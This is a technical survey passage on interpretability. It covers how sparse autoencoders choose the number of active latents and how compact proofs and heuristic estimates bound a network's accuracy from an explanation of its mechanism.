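To test the method, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They varied the number of latents and L0 while keeping the test error near 0.015, and rounded the latents to about 5 bits per nonzero value. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide SAEs with a very low L0 learned nearly whole digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result is sensible, but the researchers judged the latents by eye, and MNIST has no known true features to compare the latents with.

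Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot determine L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. At a fixed size, lowering L0 normally raises the error, so the error tolerance already determines L0, and the designer has to choose that tolerance instead.

A loose tolerance can also favour mixed latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, the SAE with mixed latents had less error than the true dictionary at an L0 of 5. If the tolerance lies between their errors, the mixed SAE meets it at that L0, but the true dictionary needs more active latents and therefore a longer message.

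No theorem shows that an MDL-SAE recovers the true features. The regret bounds for description length do not apply either, because the message omits the bits needed to correct the reconstruction. Even when the features are sparse, finding an MDL-SAE requires training many SAEs.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

A JumpReLU SAE sets each latent to zero when it falls below its learned threshold, so an input can activate any number of latents. The designer still chooses a penalty strength λ.

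A simple case suggests why a wide range of penalty strengths gave roughly the correct L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model. If the features are perpendicular and each active latent adds λ to the loss, leaving out a feature of value a removes λ from the loss but adds a² to the squared error, so the best threshold is √λ. If active features always have values between 0.8 and 1.2, every λ below 0.64 gives the same L0. If their values range continuously down to zero, any change in λ changes L0.

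Language models may be closer to the continuous case. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend that would indicate a natural level of sparsity, and treats this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition. But sparse features of widely varying strength could produce the same smooth curve.

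JumpReLU thus assumes that a feature matters when it exceeds a fixed strength. This assumption does little harm when the features are sparse and clearly on or off, but no theorem guarantees that L0 will settle at the right level. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the decoder-similarity measure was lowest at an L0 of 250 to 300 for JumpReLU but about 200 for BatchTopK.

Other designs set a separate limit on active latents for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is, then converts the estimate into the limit, k. It assumes that more complex text activates more features. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns the number of active latents as part of training, but this requires more computation and a delicate transition from soft to hard selection. Both give complex inputs more latents. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that either method chooses the right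 number.

Another option is to train one SAE for many limits at once and choose k afterwards. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports almost the same explanation scores for such an SAE at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas separately trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs became less interpretable at the higher L0. However, this design may still mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that tilting a latent slightly towards another feature reduces the error when the limit is too low. In data without noise, a small enough tilt reduces this error by more than it increases the error at higher limits, so the summed loss still favours mixing.

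### Matching the length of the activation

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule called top-AFA. If feature directions have unit length and are perpendicular, the vector of feature values has the same norm as the activation. Top-AFA therefore keeps the largest latents, choosing how many to keep so that their combined norm is as close as possible to the activation's. An extra term in the training loss penalises any remaining difference.

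Their theorem allows some overlap. If no two of the N directions overlap by more than ε, then

‖x‖²/(1 + ε(N − 1)) ≤ ‖f‖² ≤ ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(N − 1))

The upper limit applies only when ε(N − 1) is below 1. Directions with so little overlap are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than dimensions, and the limit never applies to a complete dictionary in superposition. For the three directions at 120°, ε is 1/2 and N − 1 is 2, so the product is exactly 1. Equal values on all three directions cancel, so the activation is zero however large those values are.

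In practice, top-AFA chose codes that were far from sparse. Lee and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In layer 6, the results included:

| SAE | Setting | L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.0264 |
| TopK | k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.0002 |
| Top-AFA | Loss weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| Top-AFA | Loss weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
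| Top-AFA | Loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |

With the recommended weight of 1/32, top-AFA used about twice as many latents as the larger TopK SAE and had nearly the same error. Reducing the weight to a quarter of that value cut L0 from 2,037 to 315 and made the error about 800 times as large. The weight therefore controls sparsity, as k did, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it needs tuning. The rule would work well for sparse, perpendicular features, but those are also the easiest case for an ordinary SAE.

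### Variational SAEs

Bayesian designs replace each latent's single value with a probability distribution. The encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. A KL penalty pulls every distribution towards a standard Gaussian prior. A latent that stays at the prior incurs no penalty and carries no information, so training can determine how many latents are used.

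An ordinary variational autoencoder tends to use the same latents for every input, because an unused latent produces pure noise and the decoder can ignore it only by giving it a weight of zero, which blocks it for all inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VAEase, which multiplies each sampled latent by 1 − σ. This brings an unused latent, whose σ is near 1, close to zero and barely changes an active one, whose σ is near 0. The set of active latents can then vary by input without anyone choosing k or λ.

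A theorem about VAEase's sparsity level assumes that the data lie on several manifolds and that the SAE has at least as many latents as the manifolds have dimensions in total. In the limit where the model's assumed reconstruction noise goes to zero, the best solutions reconstruct the data perfectly and use exactly r latents for almost every point on an r-dimensional manifold.

The theorem guarantees the number of active latents but not which directions they represent. It also doesn't guarantee that training finds an optimal solution. It mostly doesn't cover ordinary superposition, because each combination of active features forms its own manifold. For the earlier example of 50 features with 11 active at a time, the theorem would require about 410 billion latents.

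On synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. A TopK SAE with the correct k = 4 used 10, 10 and 7, because different points in the same subspace activated different latents. On activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase had a lower error than a TopK SAE (39.5 versus 45.1) with fewer active latents (an average of 22.5 versus 30). Lu and colleagues did not test what the latents meant.

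Adding the same Gaussian prior to a TopK SAE works badly. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) first fixed σ at 1 and turned off sampling, as existing public code does. The KL penalty then equals half the sum of the squared means. A penalty on the sum of squares cannot help identify the right axes, so only the TopK limit can identify them.

Turning sampling on and letting the SAE learn σ reduced the share of variance it explained from 0.90 to 0.33. Removing the KL penalty raised it only to 0.35, so most of the drop came from the sampling. The noise was at least 80 times as large as the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped, so two passes over the same token selected very different latents. Their overlap (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) was 0.11, compared with 0.07 for random choices. VAEase has no hard cutoff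 for noise to disturb, so this result does not count against it.

### A linear path beside the latents

Even a well-chosen L0 doesn't help with the dense subspace that Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). One response is to represent the dense part separately, much as lava does in regression.

An SAE cannot have an unrestricted linear path from input to output, because copying the input would reconstruct it perfectly. A transcoder can, because it predicts a layer's output from its input. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses the form

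f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

for one layer of Pythia-160M, with k = 32. The matrix W_skip handles whatever part of the layer's computation is linear, and the latents handle the rest. The linear path improved the approximation without lowering explanation scores. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), these skip transcoders had better explanation scores than SAEs on every model tested and did less harm to the model's predictions. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) credits the linear path with fixing this.

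However, the scores cover only the latents. In Pythia-160M, the dense matrix W_skip has about 590,000 entries that nobody has explained. If a layer passes a sparse, readable feature through linearly, W_skip can carry it without any latent representing it, so some interpretable structure may end up in W_skip even when the sparsity assumption is true. Only the sum of the latent and dense parts has to match the layer's output, and no theorem guarantees that training will divide the structure between them correctly.

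### Removing one dense direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the dense part to a single direction. Language models produce a few extremely large activation values at certain tokens. These values made the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied.

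A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any perpendicular direction of length 1. Then

cv = (c/√2)·(v + u)/√2 + (c/√2)·(v − u)/√2

so two latents can do the work of one, with their u components cancelling. TopK has no preference between these solutions as long as both fit within k, and different runs end up with different choices of u. An L1 penalty would prefer the single latent, because the pair's values add up to 1.41c instead of c.

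Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, whereas only 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 random latents. The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B was also much less accurate than its overall reconstruction error suggested. It explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first principal component.

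Their remedy, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 component, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. Its effect on the top 50 latents depends on how dominant PC1 is:

| Layer | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 matched, standard SAE | Top 50 matched, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 93–94% | 8% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle layer | 78% | 87% | 93.5% |
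| Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | 70% | 92% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B, final layer | 11% | 96% | No improvement |

With 64 active latents, bypass also reduced the error outside PC1 by 0.8% to 33.9%. Part of this gain comes from storing one extra number for PC1, but when Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 latents, bypass kept 68% to 80% of the gain in three models and 99.4% in Qwen. Bypass therefore protects against a dominant dense direction with little downside, since it takes up only one latent's place when there is no such direction.

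Bypass does not solve the wider problem of unstable latents. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match even with bypass, and probing accuracy hardly changed. In a test that used the top latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", success rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen. Bypass assumes that the dense part lies along PC1, and no theorem shows that the remainder is sparse. Bypass also removes any part of a true feature that points along PC1, so two features that differ only in that direction become indistinguishable.

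Adding an L1 penalty to TopK is a simpler alternative. On GPT-2, it raised the share of top latents with a match across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. But the penalty did not confine the dense direction to a single latent. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, and these latents still made up 73% of the top 50.

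## Proofs that stay valid when the explanation is poor

The remedies in the previous section can fail without warning when their assumptions are false. In a compact proof, researchers turn an explanation of a network into a calculation that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound is true even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation only makes the bound weaker or the calculation longer.

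Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the method. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is an ordinary mathematical argument that, for every network M of a given design,

C(M) ≤ average score of M on a stated distribution of inputs

The argument covers every network of that design, including those that work quite differently from what the researcher believes. Running C on one network's weights completes the proof for that network. The number of operations this takes is a good measure of the proof's length, because the general argument is short by comparison.

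A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but vacuous lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy, but it takes the longest and explains nothing. A good explanation should make the calculation much shorter than this while keeping the bound close to the exact accuracy. PAC-Bayes bounds also remain valid when the prior is wrong, but they hold with high probability over a random sample, whereas these bounds are certain.

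### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each transformer has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average and gets the highest output score.

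The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. The brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A second proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. For the input (10, 25, 50, 30), it checks simpler inputs with the same maximum and the same last number, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (25, 25, 50, 30). If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original, because a mixture of two distracting numbers can do no more harm than the worse one alone. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number. It is called the cubic proof because the number of these combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

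Shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, so they rely more on the explanation. They group all numbers far enough below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. They count any input with a number too close to the maximum as an error, even though the network usually gets it right. Three copies of 49 next to a 50 take 47% of the attention, while three copies of 45 take less than 1%. A proof that needs a gap of 5 counts every input with a number one to four below the maximum as an error, so its accuracy bound cannot exceed 77%.

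Some of these proofs also use low-rank structure. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, with one entry for each pair of last number and attended number. Its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the matrix is nearly rank one. These proofs calculate with a low-rank approximation of the matrix and bound the effect of the rest. They can do the same for the direct path, which carries the last number straight to the output.

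| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention, cruder error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path, cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Cutting the operations by a further factor of 16, however, loses another 25 points.

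"Regrouping" shows how understanding can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a program must bound the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has only enough compute to vary two of the three variables at once. Let f = −10y and g = 10y, where y is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but adding the separate minima gives −10 because each part uses a different y. If the researcher knows that g hardly depends on z, the program can move g's average over z into the first part, and the bound becomes 0.

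The method also worked on longer inputs. In 604 more models, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. Brute force on twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes.

Gross and colleagues also tested what happens when the low-rank assumption is less accurate. Among proofs of the same type that used the cruder error bound, the bounds were higher for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank one. The ratio of the first two singular values accounted for about 41% of the variation. This is some evidence that the bound weakens gradually as the assumption gets worse. Across different types of proof, however, those that used more understanding gave weaker bounds, because they were also shorter. A weak bound therefore counts against an explanation only when compared with proofs of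 similar length.

### Small errors that a proof cannot cancel

The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them out shows that the rank-one approximation has a small error, but it lengthens the proof. A shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately. The remainders look like noise, and the proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound vacuous.

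A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every entry in the four leftover matrices is a or −a. Each entry of their product is then a sum over 32³ paths, each contributing a⁴ or −a⁴. The sum is typically about 32^1.5 × a⁴ in size if the signs are random, but 32³ × a⁴, 181 times larger, if they all agree. A proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for the larger figure.

The explanation may be entirely correct here, and what it leaves out may be only noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such noise cancels out. If so, better interpretability would not shorten the proof. They call this the main obstacle to scaling the method.

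### Rival explanations of the same network

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks they had trained to combine two permutations of five objects. Under an earlier explanation, each neuron gives the same response to all permutations in certain groups, called cosets. Wu and colleagues also explain how the neurons fit together, proposing that their weights come from a small set of vectors that every permutation only rearranges, with at least one neuron for each pair of vectors.

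Their program uses an explanation of the real network to build an idealised one. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads in the idealised network, and bounds how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is 5 and those differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A false explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the program can prove the real network right on few inputs or none.

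With the new explanation, 45 of the 100 networks had a bound of at least 95%, in about a third of the time brute force took. Roughly half had a bound near zero. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The failure was visible and the bounds were still true, but the bounds did not weaken gradually.

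The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network, although its observations about individual neurons were correct. It left too much unspecified, so the program had to use the worst case for the rest. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it. The proofs were still more informative than an earlier test that altered parts of the network, because that test gave similar results on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true.

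### A true bound with a mechanism missing

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the layer of 512 neurons, but not how the layer does its work. Yip and colleagues showed that its neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

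The integral runs from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and c is a candidate answer. The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Because the curve's slope has a known limit, the widths and positions of the rectangles are enough to bound the error for all inputs at once.

For the four frequencies in the main model, the bounds on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Any bound below 1 is informative, so these support the explanation, but they are more than ten times the actual errors. The researchers could not find an efficient way to prove that rectangles packed too densely in one place offset gaps in another.

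The explanation was also incomplete. It predicted that scores would shrink for certain pairs of a and b, but a formula without this shrinkage fitted the network's outputs better, explaining 98% of the variance instead of 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the first, and this response compensates for the shrinkage. The error bound still held because it covered only the part of the layer's computation that the integral describes.

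### Learned dictionaries and larger models

All these proofs required people to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of latents. The proof moves through the network one layer at a time:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

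K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer could double the existing error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound would reach about 41 after 12 layers. The bounds were vacuous for the full language models studied and informative only within individual layers of neurons.

Part of the new error arises when several latents affect the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters, the strongest latent supplied on average only 30% of what each neuron received from all latents. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, which makes bounds easier to prove. But the penalty is another prior, favouring latents that are easy to reason about, and these may not be the network's own features.

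Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more limited result about GPT-2. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, enclose the resulting activations at one layer in a region, and prove an upper bound on an SAE's reconstruction error throughout that region. A separate search for points with high error gives a lower bound on the largest error. A search alone, such as the one for harmful masks in parameter decomposition, can miss the worst case.

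Both figures rose in later layers, so cautious bounds alone do not explain the growing error. Retraining one SAE on whole regions cut the proven error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest latents were certain to remain among the strongest after a change of wording. The model may be partly responsible, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The regions at successive layers do not yet connect, so there is no guarantee for the whole model.

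### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between parts, even those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure unless someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate if the digits have no relevant pattern. ARC's heuristic estimate for the four-number networks was much closer to their true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

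ARC compares such explanations by adding the bits of surprise in the explanation to the bits that remain in the behaviour once the explanation is known, much as a two-part code does. For example, a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE has 256 bits of surprise without an explanation, one for each output. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise.

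ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the target that, given a suitable explanation, an estimate should be at least as accurate on average as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. The main attraction is estimating the probability of rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to measure with any feasible amount of sampling.

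In the same example, if the three failures always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A proof that did not assume independence would give an upper bound of one in a million whether the failures were independent or always happened together. An incomplete explanation therefore makes a proven upper bound on the failure probability too high, but it can make an estimate too low.

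So far the strongest results concern untrained networks. The best algorithms in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimated the average output of random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases they used less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling needed for the same accuracy. The algorithms rely on the weights being random. Training creates structure that they do not track, and ARC has not yet extended them to trained networks.

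### What a tight bound certifies

A compact proof certifies a stated score on a stated distribution. For the four-number task, the distribution is uniform over all possible inputs. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 of them, and someone who chose only those inputs could see the network fail every time. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs bound separate groups of inputs, so others can reweight the groups for a different distribution. Defining the inputs or a correct answer would be much harder for a language model.

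Sampling is also a strong alternative when the only goal is to bound a network's accuracy. Testing an average network on 10,000 random inputs would typically show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is at least 98.7%, which is higher than the cubic proof's bound. However, the proof's bound is certain, and the proof also helps evaluate the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a good explanation should make the bound tight and the proof short.

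Even a short, tight proof does not single out one explanation. In the four-number networks, the attention scores depend on the product QKᵀ of two weight matrices. Many other pairs of matrices have the same product, as with a dictionary and its feature values. A proof that uses only the product therefore gives the same bound in the same number of steps, whichever internal directions a researcher believes the head uses.
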